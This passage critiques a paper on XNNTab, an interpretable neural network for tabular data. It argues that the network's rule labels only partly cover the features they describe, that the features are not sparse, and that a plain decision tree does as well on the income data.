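XNNTab matches the ordinary neural network on both datasets. Elhadri and colleagues call it fully interpretable, which seems too strong. They required each rule to pick out only people who strongly activate the feature, but a rule can still miss many of them. The rule above covers 76% of the people who strongly activate its feature. Another rule, for women aged 18 or under who work at most 24 hours a week, covers only 24%. A reader would take that feature to be about teenage girls with part-time jobs, but most of the people who strongly activate it don't fit that description.

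The label is too narrow here, whereas the label for the French living rooms was too broad. The prediction also depends on how strong each feature is, while a rule can only be true or false, so two people who satisfy the same rules can get different predictions.

The features aren't very sparse either. On average, 30 of the 64 are strongly active for each person in the income data, and many of their rules overlap. Three of the rules describe unmarried, less educated people under about 38, 35 and 32, respectively. Elhadri and colleagues suggest removing such duplicates in future work.

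On the income data, the decision tree is as accurate as XNNTab, and the tree's rules are the model itself, so they cover every case exactly. The argument for XNNTab is stronger on the bank data, where it beats the tree by 1.2 percentage points, but its rules still only partly describe the features behind the prediction.
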